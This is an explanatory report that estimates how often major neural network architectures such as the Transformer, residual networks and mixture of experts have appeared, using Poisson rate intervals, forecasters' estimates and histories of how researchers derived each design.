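# How often major neural network architectures appear, and what automated search has found

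## What an architecture is and what counts as a major innovation

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The network's architecture specifies which kinds of operations it contains, in what order they run, and which outputs feed which inputs. People usually choose the architecture first, and training then sets the weights. The best-known architecture, the Transformer, dates from 2017 and underlies most large language models.

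Forecasters want to know how often new architectures appear because they disagree about how far AI will speed up its own development. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters (skilled generalists) gave 8%. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argued that AI can already do most of the engineering in AI development, but did not think in May 2026 that it could yet invent an idea of the rarer kind that includes the Transformer. Clark added that it might not need to. A forecast of when AI will produce such an idea can start from the base rate, which is how often people have done so. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts trend-breaking breakthroughs,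 at least for automating software engineering, at "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates a 25% chance of an advance as large as the Transformer within three years, based on the nine years since the Transformer appeared. A steady rate of one a decade gives about 26% over three years, so the two estimates nearly agree. Both depend on what counts as a breakthrough, though. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks includes training from human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024), neither of which changed the architecture.

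### Parameters, loss and FLOPs

One layer of the Transformer is simple enough to write out. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design, defined its feed-forward layer as

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is a list of 512 numbers that represents one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The layer multiplies x by a table of weights W₁ to get 2,048 numbers, adds an offset from b₁ to each, replaces every negative result with zero, and then uses W₂ and b₂ to get back to 512 numbers. The entries of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the layer's parameters, the about 2.1 million numbers that training can change. The architecture includes the formula but not the values of the parameters.

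Training repeats one step many times. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula computes a score for how wrong they are, called the training loss, and an optimizer slightly adjusts every parameter in a direction that should lower the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token.

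Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. The smaller of the two main Transformers in the 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train for English-to-German translation and scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system in the comparison, which combined several convolutional networks, took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored 26.36. The Transformer scored higher with about a twenty-third of the computation. When two methods are compared at equal performance, the compute-equivalent gain is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one.

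### Architecture, optimizer, data and recipe

Vaswani and colleagues described the architecture, data, optimizer and training recipe under separate headings. Later comparisons often conflate them, although any one can change while the others stay the same. The architecture was the Transformer, and the English-to-German data were about 4.5 million sentence pairs. The optimizer was Adam, a standard rule for turning the loss into parameter updates. The training recipe included 100,000 steps for the smaller model, an update size that grew for 4,000 steps and then shrank, and several methods to reduce overfitting, such as randomly dropping 10% of the values inside the network.

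*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) showed that better training methods can produce much of the gain credited to a new architecture. They took a 200-layer ResNet, an image-recognition design from 2015, and trained it with methods from around 2020. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, rose from 79.0% to 82.2% with no change to the architecture. Two small architectural changes then raised it to 83.4%, so the training methods accounted for roughly three quarters of the total gain. This split is only a rough guide because the changes interact. Longer training alone lowered accuracy, and it helped only when combined with measures against overfitting. Still, the result undermines any comparison between a new architecture trained with modern methods and an old one trained with its original methods, which Bello and colleagues described as common in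 the field.

Training every network with the same recipe does not fully solve the problem. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), a 50-layer ResNet did best with the recipe that used the most computation of the three tested, while an image-recognition Transformer did better with one that used less. A fair comparison requires tuning the recipe for each architecture, which takes a lot of computation.

Bello and colleagues treated a network's size separately from its architecture, which is sensible because a network with the same plan and twice as many layers has the same architecture. As many vision papers do, they used "FLOPs" to mean the number of operations needed to process a single image, not the total computation used in training.

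### Five designs

The main architectures differ mostly in how information from one part of an input reaches another.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image or sequence, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the input. Distant positions can affect each other only through a stack of layers. ResNet is a convolutional network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

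A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running state, which it computes from the previous state and the new element. During training, corrections passed back through many steps tend to fade. The LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) reduces this problem with gates that control what the state keeps. Because each step depends on the result of the one before, the network cannot process the positions in a sentence in parallel during training.

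Attention connects every position to every other in a single step. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, and its output is an average of all the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where dₖ is the length of a key. The Transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers and uses no recurrence or convolution. This allows parallel training, but the computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

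A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block with many such blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024 that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time.

A state-space model also carries a running state. Its mathematical form, which comes from control theory, permits parallel training and keeps computation roughly proportional to the length of the sequence. *Mamba* (2023) made the update rule depend on the input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) reports that pure state-space models remain weaker at retrieving exact details from earlier text. Hybrid designs add attention layers to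 compensate.

### Three levels of novelty

A reader can work out what a new architecture paper changed as soon as it appears, but it may take years to see who adopted the change. The two higher levels of novelty both depend on adoption.

A default replacement is a new architecture that displaces the standard one across most tasks in a field. The Transformer is the clear example in language. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced it, recurrent networks, especially the LSTM, were the standard choice for modelling text. One test is to compare the design a competent team would have picked by default before the paper with the one it would pick now. The Manifold prediction market question *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* lists usable evidence: top scores on the major benchmarks, prevalence in deployed systems and published research, and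 adoption by the major labs.

By that test the Transformer still holds its place. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) found in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* that, in October 2025, no model in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, was known to use an alternative. By May 2026 several open models that mix full attention with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the text, had entered the top 20. Fichtl and colleagues class these as hybrids, but the models are still built from attention and feed-forward blocks, so it seems wrong to say they have displaced the Transformer.

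A major innovation is an architectural idea that most leading models in a field adopt, whether or not it replaces the default. The test is whether more than half of the leading models with public designs use it. Mixture of experts meets this test. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* reports that every major frontier model with downloadable weights in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts the share at over 60% of frontier models released in 2025. Neither is a careful census, and models with secret designs are hard to include in any count. Ideas can also become widely used long after they are invented. For example, the 2017 Transformer paper already had a mixture-of-experts system among its baselines.

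A change counts as a component change if it modifies one part of an architecture and the old part could be put back without altering the overall design. Raschka lists several that have spread since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For example, SwiGLU has replaced GELU as the activation function, the nonlinear step inside the feed-forward block.

Component changes that nearly everyone adopts, such as SwiGLU, are hard to classify. SwiGLU and mixture of experts both change only the feed-forward block, but mixture of experts changes which parameters run for which token, while SwiGLU does the same job as GELU a little better. This report counts a change as a major innovation if it alters the routes that information takes through the network or which parts of the network run. Any other change is a component change, however popular it becomes. This is a convention, and some cases will be arguable.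 It strongly affects the base rate, because counting every popular activation function and normalization method would produce far more major innovations.

An idea can qualify at one level but not at another. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* excludes anything like mixture of experts because it requires a model meaningfully different from a Transformer. *Mamba* meets neither of the two higher levels and remains a proposal with some uptake. It drops attention altogether, which makes it a candidate for default replacement, but as of the 2025 survey no leading general-purpose model was known to be built on it, and mid-sized hybrids that include its layers were a minority.

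### What "found by search" means

Neural architecture search hands part of the design work to a machine. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides the procedure into a search space, meaning every design the procedure can produce; a search strategy, which picks the next candidate; and performance estimation, which predicts how good a candidate is, often without training it in full. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) frames the problem as one minimisation inside another:

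w\*(A) = the weights that minimise the training loss of architecture A

A\* = the architecture in the search space 𝒜 whose weights w\*(A) give the lowest loss on held-out validation data

People define the search space 𝒜, choose the loss and the data, and often supply a starting design. The search then returns an architecture A\*. An architecture is "found by search" to the extent that its performance comes from the search rather than from choices people made in setting it up.

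In some searches that extent is small. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search with Performance Prediction* (2021) uses a search space that a Google Brain team designed for image recognition. The machine builds a small module, called a cell, from at most seven nodes and nine connections. Two of the nodes are the input and the output, and each of the others performs one of three operations that people picked in advance. People also decided how to stack copies of the cell into a full network. The best cell reached 94.5% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification test. The machine chose only the wiring and where to place the three operations, so no result could have included a fourth operation, such as attention.

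LFM2, a language model that Liquid AI built for small devices, shows why the answer is a matter of degree. Fichtl and colleagues trace it to a search framework named STAR. STAR's developers defined a mathematical family that covers the popular sequence-model designs, and they set targets such as prediction quality, memory use and speed on the device. An evolutionary algorithm then bred and selected combinations within that family, and people made "slight modifications" to the result to produce LFM2. The algorithm had a great deal of freedom in arranging the parts, so it is fair to say that search found the arrangement of LFM2's layers, but people had defined the ingredients.

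Systems built on language models don't choose from a short list of operations, so it is harder to tell how much of a design came from people. ASI-ARCH, the system in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), generated 1,773 architectures. Its developers had a language model label each component as coming from the human literature, the system's earlier experiments or an original idea. Components credited to earlier experiments made up 38.2% of all components and 44.8% of those in the top-performing architectures. The labels are one model's judgement, so the percentages are rough, but the developers also concluded that the system usually builds on existing knowledge.

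In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a language model that ran its own experiments raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27 percentage points. About four fifths of the gain came from one early decision to add a feed-forward layer after each attention block. The agent did not choose this from a list of options, but the design has been part of the Transformer since 2017 and had very probably appeared many times in the model's training text.

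## How often major architectures have appeared

Between 2012 and 2026, two architectures became the standard design across a whole field: deep convolutional networks in image recognition and the Transformer in language. These two default replacements give a rate of 0.13 a year, or one every seven and a half years. Major innovations, which include the default replacements, came about three times as often. Because the rate of default replacements is based on only two events, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.016 to 0.48 a year. Several classifications are also open to dispute, and changing one can move a rate by half.

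### The dated record

The table lists each idea with the year of the paper that presented it in the form the field later used. The adoption year is roughly the year by which most leading work in the field used the idea.

| Idea | First published | General adoption | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | 2013 | Same event as deep convolutional networks |
| LSTM | 1997 | about 2016 | Default replacement (text) |
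| Deep convolutional networks trained on graphics processors | 2012 | 2013 | Default replacement (vision) |
| Attention | 2014 | by 2017 | Major innovation |
| Residual connections | 2015 | by 2017 | Major innovation |
| Transformer | 2017 | by 2020 | Default replacement (language) |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2017 | 2025 | Major innovation |
| Vision Transformer | 2020 | early 2020s | Major innovation, doubtful |
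| State-space models | 2021 | none in pure form | Proposal with some uptake |
| Hybrids of recurrent and attention layers | about 2023 | 2026, open models only | Major innovation, provisional |

Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but image recognition relied mostly on hand-engineered features until 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network trained on graphics processors, in the ImageNet contest. *Why This Essay, and Why Now* (2026), a history of 13 AI breakthroughs, gives its top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses) as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The plots in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* show one or two deep-learning entries in 2012 and almost only deep-learning entries a year later. This is the fastest takeover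 in the table, and it fits the test for a default replacement. It stretches the definition, though, because AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old, and most of what was new was the depth, the hardware and the training methods. If only new architectures counted, the Transformer would be the only default replacement since 2012.

The LSTM raises the opposite problem, since the field adopted it long after its design appeared. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) still described neural translation as newly emerging. The paper's best recurrent network scored 28.45 on BLEU, against 33.30 for Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase. By 2016 the best published results on a large language-modelling benchmark came from stacked LSTMs, according to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini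 and colleagues, 2017). The LSTM therefore displaced the older standard about 19 years after its publication in 1997, and that publication date falls outside a window that begins in 2012.

Attention and residual connections each spread within about three years. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation network and raised its BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75, with both versions trained on sentences of up to 50 words. By 2017, Vaswani and colleagues called attention an integral part of strong sequence models, nearly always used alongside a recurrent network. Attention was a major innovation at that point but not a new default, because most models still used a recurrent network. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used residual connections to train networks of up to 152 layers, and won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest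 with them. Two years later, Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around every sub-layer of the Transformer. Residual connections change how information flows through a network, so they count as more than a component change.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues wrote in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that the Transformer had become the de facto standard for language tasks, while its use in vision remained limited.

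Mixture of experts has at least three possible dates. Shazeer and colleagues trace the idea to 1991, when the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 other researchers put mixtures inside a deeper network. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues made the router sparse, so that only a handful of experts, out of as many as thousands, ran for each input, and today's language models rely on this sparsity. Their experts sat between LSTM layers, months before the Transformer appeared. General adoption came around 2025, judging by counts of open models from ByteByteGo and Dubach.

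The Vision Transformer is the weakest of the settled entries. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut an image into patches, treated each patch as a token and fed the sequence to an almost unmodified Transformer. They got excellent results when they pretrained it on large amounts of data. The architecture was therefore not new, and it is in the table because of its reputation in vision rather than a census of leading models. It could be ranked higher, as a second replacement of the default architecture in vision, but the 2021 results for ResNets trained with modern recipes count against that.

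#### Are hybrids a major innovation?

Hybrids are the hardest case, and the evidence on them has changed quickly since Fichtl and colleagues' survey of October 2025. In September 2026, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues called mixing full attention with recurrent layers "the leading paradigm" among the best open-weight models, naming Kimi K3 and the Nemotron, Qwen and MiniMax families (*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*). A month later, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* combined such a hybrid with a mixture of experts.

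These models have few attention layers. Of the models Bandarkar and colleagues studied, Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, and a small Granite model has nine for each. In Nemotron-H, four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers, according to *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026).

Hybrids probably pass the more-than-half test for a major innovation, but Bandarkar and colleagues gave no share, and "leading paradigm" could mean only a plurality. The main count below excludes hybrids, and a separate row adds them.

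A bolder reading is that hybrids have already replaced the Transformer, at least among open models. Most of the attention layers are gone in these hybrids, and the change seems to go deeper than a switch to sparse attention. Bandarkar and colleagues measured how similarly each layer of a model represents the same sentence in two languages. The similarity rose and fell smoothly across the layers of ordinary Transformers, but changed abruptly near the full-attention layers in all four recurrent hybrids. Two models that mixed full attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to recent tokens, showed no such jumps.

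The best evidence on the other side comes from Kale and colleagues, who gave twelve models questions that require two lookups, such as finding a ball given that it belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. In every model, an attention layer did the second lookup, from "Alice" to "garden". In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that step on a task with arbitrary symbols and 86% on a task with everyday words. Some hybrids could also retrieve a fact from recurrent memory after the last attention layer, but they still did most of the lookup through attention.

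The boundary between attention and recurrence is blurry. Researchers showed in 2020 that attention without its softmax step is mathematically a kind of recurrence, and Bandarkar and colleagues use the word "attention" for both kinds of layer. On a Metaculus question from 2024, 19 forecasters gave Transformers a 98% chance of still leading most language benchmarks at the start of 2027, though that figure may partly reflect a broad definition of "transformer". It seems too early to call hybrids a default replacement for Transformers, because hybrids still depend on attention and nobody outside the companies knows what the leading closed models use.

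### Rates and intervals

If k events happened in T years, the simplest estimate of the yearly rate is k/T. The uncertainty around it needs a model of how events arrive. The usual choice is the Poisson model, in which events come at a constant average rate λ, and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of exactly k events in T years is then

P(k) = e^(−λT) (λT)^k / k!

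The exact 95% interval contains every rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For default replacements since 2012, k = 2 and T = 15. Write m for λT, the expected number of events in the window. The lower limit is the value of m at which two or more events would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.025, which gives m = 0.242

The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer events would have only a 2.5% chance:

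e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.025, which gives m = 7.22

Dividing both limits by 15 gives 0.016 and 0.48 events a year. The lower limit implies a new default about every 62 years on average, and the upper limit implies one about every two years.

| Level and window | Events (k) | Years (T) | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default replacements, 2012–2026 | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.016–0.48 |
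| Default replacements, 1986–2026 | 3 | 41 | 0.073 | 0.015–0.21 |
| Major innovations, 2012–2026 | 6 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.15–0.87 |
| Major innovations, 1986–2026 | 7 | 41 | 0.17 | 0.069–0.35 |
| Major innovations with hybrids, 2012–2026 | 7 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.19–0.96 |
| Major innovations with hybrids, 1986–2026 | 8 | 41 | 0.20 | 0.084–0.38 |

Component changes have no row. Their rate would depend almost entirely on how small a change qualified.

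The disputed classifications matter most for default replacements. Counting either the Vision Transformer or the hybrids as a default replacement gives three since 2012, a rate of 0.20 per year (0.041 to 0.58). Counting both gives 0.27 (0.073 to 0.68). Counting neither, and excluding deep convolutional networks as an old design, gives 0.067 (0.0017 to 0.37).

The longer window starts in 1986, the year David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method used to train every design in the table. The 26 years from 1986 to 2011 add only one event, the LSTM, so the rate of default replacements drops by almost half and the rate of major innovations by more than half.

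That imbalance is a reason to doubt that the rate is constant. Under a Poisson process, each of the seven major innovations since 1986 would be equally likely to fall in any year, and the chance that at least six would fall in the last 15 years is about 1.2%. For default replacements, the same calculation gives about 30% for at least two out of three, so their timing is quite compatible with a constant rate. The 1.2% makes the evidence against a constant rate look somewhat stronger than it is, since people choose 2012 as a dividing line because so much happened afterwards.

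The events don't look independent either. The Transformer combined attention with residual connections, and the Vision Transformer is a Transformer. Noam Shazeer was first author on the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper and co-invented the Transformer. When one event makes others more likely, the record provides less evidence than the same number of independent events would, so the intervals in the table are too narrow.

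### What biases the count

Counts of modern architectures usually start in 2012 because AlexNet won the ImageNet competition that year. Starting there guarantees at least one event in the count, so AlexNet's appearance is not evidence about the rate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) recommend dropping the first event when the observation period was chosen to start with that event. Their example is a list of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, which starts with the Antonine Plague of the 2nd century only because that is the earliest one on record.

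Excluding AlexNet leaves one replacement of the default architecture in 15 years, or 0.067 a year, close to the rate since 1986. It also leaves five major innovations, or 0.33 a year (0.11 to 0.78).

As a second adjustment, Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary event to every record, because otherwise a record without events would imply that the event can never happen. For default replacements the two adjustments cancel, and their method again gives an average rate of 2/15, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.37. They warn that the imaginary event makes the method too aggressive when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. The method is therefore reasonable for someone with no other information, but a poor choice for someone who already believes that new defaults are rare.

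All six settled events since 2012 date from 2020 or earlier. The gap since then may be real, but the adoption lags in the table are long enough to explain it. Attention, residual connections and the Transformer took up to about three years to be widely adopted, sparse mixture of experts took eight, and the LSTM took nearly two decades. A major idea from 2023 or 2024 may well be in the literature now with only a few users.

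One response is to end the window in 2020, which gives six major innovations in nine years, or 0.67 a year (0.24 to 1.5). That rate is surely too high, since the window both starts and ends on an event. Another response is to date events by adoption. Three architectures replaced earlier defaults from 2012 to 2026 (convolutional networks, the LSTM and the Transformer), a rate of 0.20 a year. This avoids most of the recognition problem, but it measures when fields changed their default architectures, so it is less useful for estimating when someone will next invent one.

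A rate per year doesn't account for the number of researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI researchers has doubled every five years. About 88% of all research effort since 1986 would then fall in the last 15 years. At a constant rate of innovation per researcher, about six of the seven major innovations should also fall in that period, and six do. Under this assumption, a constant rate per researcher explains the scarcity of early innovations better than a constant rate per year.

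However, it fits the recent record poorly. Under the same assumption, more than half of the effort since 2012 came in 2022 to 2026, so three or four of the six innovations should date from those years. None do, and counting the hybrids would add only one. Either each researcher now produces fewer major innovations or the field has yet to recognise the latest ones, and both are probably true to some degree.

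Redwood Research gives another reason to expect fewer standout breakthroughs as the field grows. With more people working, total progress is the sum of more contributions, so it becomes smoother and any single contribution is less likely to break the trend. Redwood Research acknowledges that this argument is weaker if the sizes of contributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormously larger than the rest, because one of those can dominate the sum however many others there are.

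**Fame.** The candidates in the table are ideas that people remember. This is partly justified, because both levels require adoption and adopted ideas tend to become famous. But fame also determines which paper's date is used. *Why This Essay, and Why Now* pairs each of its breakthroughs with a less famous precursor. For example, Highway Networks appeared seven months before He and colleagues' paper and also let information skip layers, through learned gates. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had trained deep convolutional networks on graphics processors in 2011 and won several contests with small images.

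Most of these shifts in date don't affect the rates, but Cireşan's would move an event out of the window that starts in 2012.

The table probably also misses events because it covers only vision and text, the two fields with the best-known histories. A similar search through speech recognition or robotics might find more replacements of a default architecture, which would make the rate for AI as a whole higher than 0.13.

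### Other people's counts

*Why This Essay, and Why Now* lists 13 breakthroughs from AlexNet to the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, or 0.87 a year. Four of them are architectures in the sense used here: AlexNet, ResNet, the Transformer and the Vision Transformer. The others include training objectives, a fine-tuning method, a corrected scaling law and a faster way to compute attention. Four in 15 years is 0.27 a year (0.073 to 0.68), somewhat below the 0.40 for major innovations. The essay treats the 2014 attention paper as an ancestor of the Transformer and mentions mixture of experts only in passing. The choice of breakthroughs is subjective, as the essay acknowledges.

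Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave a shorter list in 2026: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the Transformer (2017), training from human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). Four of these date from 2010 or later, a rate of 0.24 a year. Only deep learning and the Transformer correspond to default replacements, and two in 17 years is a rate of 0.12 a year, close to the 0.13 above. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Alexander listed much the same famous events.

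Alexander used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine more years. For an advance as large as deep learning, it is 16 years. In general, if the last event was T years ago, the rule gives a probability of T/(T + t) that nothing comparable happens in the next t years. This probability is 75% when t = T/3, which gives his 25% chances within three and five years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same probabilities for a record with a single event. The method uses only the latest landmark of each size and ignores the spacing of the earlier ones on the list, including the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning.

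He defended the constant yearly rate by arguing that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the time between advances stays about constant. But he thought the true wait would be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to it.

Alexander also expects the leading labs to avoid risky new paradigms while larger language models keep improving, and to try the alternatives "already lying around" once they stop. If he is right, the timing of the next change in default architecture depends on when larger Transformers stop improving, so the past rate is less useful for predicting it.

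Redwood Research estimates about one trend-breaking breakthrough every ten years, or 0.1 a year, which lies between the table's rates of 0.073 and 0.13 for default replacements. But the estimate covers a different kind of event. A new training method could qualify if it sharply accelerated the automation of software engineering, while an architecture that spread gradually would not. Redwood Research also expects the effect of a large breakthrough to spread out over time as people work out how to use it, which makes such events hard to date. The estimate looks like a considered judgement rather than a tally, so its closeness to the table's rates only mildly supports them.

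In *AI Architecture*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that AI developers have repeatedly started over with new architectures. He judged that large language models are about as impressive, relative to what came before, as the best new systems of earlier decades. He concluded that recent advances fall within the usual range of frequency and "lumpiness" (the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones). He gave no dates or counts, and he seems to use "architecture" more broadly than the neural-network designs in the table.

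The table supports Hanson on default replacements, whose spacing since 1986 is consistent with a constant rate. It supports him less on major innovations, where one event in 26 years followed by six in 15 is hard to reconcile with such a rate. Growth in the number of researchers and better memory of recent work could explain the difference without any change in how innovation happens. Hanson could also reasonably reply that the history of neural networks over those 26 years leaves out most of what AI researchers were building.

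Hanson also proposed settling the matter by defining a probability distribution over all possible AI architectures, using no knowledge of which ones work, and then recording how probable each new system was under it. These probabilities would show the size of each step without relying on anyone's list of famous papers. He did not say how to choose the distribution, which is difficult because an architecture that is short to describe in one notation can be long in another.

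## How people found the major architectures

People found the major architectures mostly by reworking mechanisms that others had already published. The original papers document this for residual networks, the Transformer and mixture of experts. The time between the first mechanism and the paper that established the architecture ranged from seven months to 26 years. In each case, an automated search would have needed more than the right components to find the architecture.

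### From Highway Networks to ResNet

Before 2015, adding layers to a convolutional network helped only up to a point. On ImageNet, He and colleagues measured an error of 27.94% for a plain 18-layer network and 28.54% for a plain 34-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting could not explain the result. It could have matched the shallower network if its extra layers had copied their input, but training did not find a solution that good.

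Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had published a remedy seven months before the ResNet paper. A highway layer computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

Here H(x) is the layer's ordinary output, and T(x) is a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. When T(x) is near 0, the layer copies its input. Srivastava and colleagues took the gates from the LSTM and started each one with a negative offset, so the network mostly copied its input at first. Their networks of up to 100 layers trained well on MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, while plain networks got much worse with depth. They also tested on CIFAR-10, but not ImageNet.

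ResNet's version has no gates:

y = F(x) + x

A ResNet block outputs F(x) + x, where F(x) is the output of two or three ordinary layers and x is the block's input, carried forward by a shortcut that adds no parameters. Adding these shortcuts cut a 34-layer network's ImageNet error from 28.54% to 25.03%. On CIFAR-10, the best 110-layer ResNet had an error of 6.43% with 1.7 million parameters, compared with 7.54% for a 19-layer highway network with 2.3 million.

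Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work, so they may not have arrived at ResNet by removing the gates from them. Shortcuts with a fixed weight of 1.0 are also older than both papers. The Substack writer akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, traces them to Sepp Hochreiter's diploma thesis of June 1991.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) gives the best evidence that the gates did harm. He, Zhang and colleagues put highway-style gates into a 110-layer ResNet and tried starting offsets from 0 to −10. The best gated version had an error of 8.70% on CIFAR-10, against 6.61% without gates, and training failed at every offset from 0 to −5. They argue that a plain shortcut passes the training signal back unchanged, while a gate can shrink it at every block. If each shortcut halved the signal, the part that travels only along shortcuts would shrink by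 a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, across the network's 54 blocks.

Another variant had gates only on the shortcuts. It could have learned to keep them open, which would have made it an ordinary ResNet, but it still did slightly worse than one at best (6.91% error) and much worse with an offset of 0 (12.86%). The gates therefore seem to have made training harder without limiting what the network could represent.

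An automated search could have taken this step with little compute, since He and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on two GPUs. It would have needed to allow replacing a learned part with a constant and to test deep networks, because at 18 layers shortcuts barely changed the ImageNet error (27.88% with them, 27.94% without). He and colleagues also saw no advantage from a shortcut around a single layer, so a search that tried only single-layer shortcuts would have missed the idea.

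### From attention to the Transformer

Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a single fixed-length vector and another, the decoder, to write the translation from it. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected in 2014 that this vector was a bottleneck. Each time their decoder wrote a word, a small network scored every source word against the decoder's previous state, and a softmax turned the scores into weights for averaging the source words' vectors. The older design's translations got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best version with this mechanism, called attention, held up even at 50 words or more. Because each score depended on the previous state, the decoder still had to work one word at a time.

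Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, dropped the recurrent network in their model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model aligns each word with related words in the other sentence, compares each aligned pair with a small feed-forward network, and adds up the results. The alignment score for words a and b is F(a) · F(b), so the model runs the network F once per word instead of once per pair.

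The model reached 86.3% accuracy with 382,000 parameters, matching an LSTM-based model with 3.4 million. An optional step, now called self-attention, let each word also attend to other words in its own sentence and raised accuracy to 86.8%. But the model made little use of word order. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog inside, it inferred that a dog was pulling the horses.

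Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of that paper, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention altogether, according to the note on contributions by Vaswani and colleagues. Noam Shazeer supplied three of the parts that made this work:

- **Scaling.** The dot product of two random vectors of length dₖ has a variance of dₖ, so long vectors produce large scores. Large scores push the softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish. Dividing by √dₖ prevents this.
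- **Several heads.** Eight smaller attention operations run side by side, so that a token can draw on different kinds of information at once. A single head scored 0.9 BLEU points lower.
- **Position signals.** Attention alone treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, so the model adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each token to mark its place.

The team also stacked six layers in each half of the model. A version with two layers in each half scored 23.7 on BLEU, compared with 25.8 for six.

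Most of these ingredients had been published by 2016, so a searcher that recombined published parts could have come close. But several changes had to be made together. A translator without recurrence or position signals can't use word order, so a search that changed one part at a time and kept only improvements would probably have rejected it. Self-attention added only half a percentage point on the inference task, which would have given a searcher little reason to build a whole architecture around it. Translation was a better test but took more compute. Training each base model took eight GPUs 12 hours, so 50 candidates would have needed 4,800 GPU-hours.

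### Mixture of experts, from 1991 to today's models

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks together so that each learned to handle part of the data. In their demonstration, this divided a vowel-recognition task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. The method did not yet save computation.

By 2017, researchers wanted larger models without a matching rise in computation. Shazeer and colleagues listed why earlier attempts to run only part of a network had disappointed. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and the connections between them are slow relative to the GPUs themselves. Earlier work had used at most 600,000 images, too few to train a very large model. Routing also shrinks batches, the groups of examples that a GPU processes together. If a router sends each of b examples to k of n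 experts, each expert receives only about kb/n examples. With 1,024 examples and 4 of 4,096 experts, each expert receives about one example, which wastes most of the GPU's speed.

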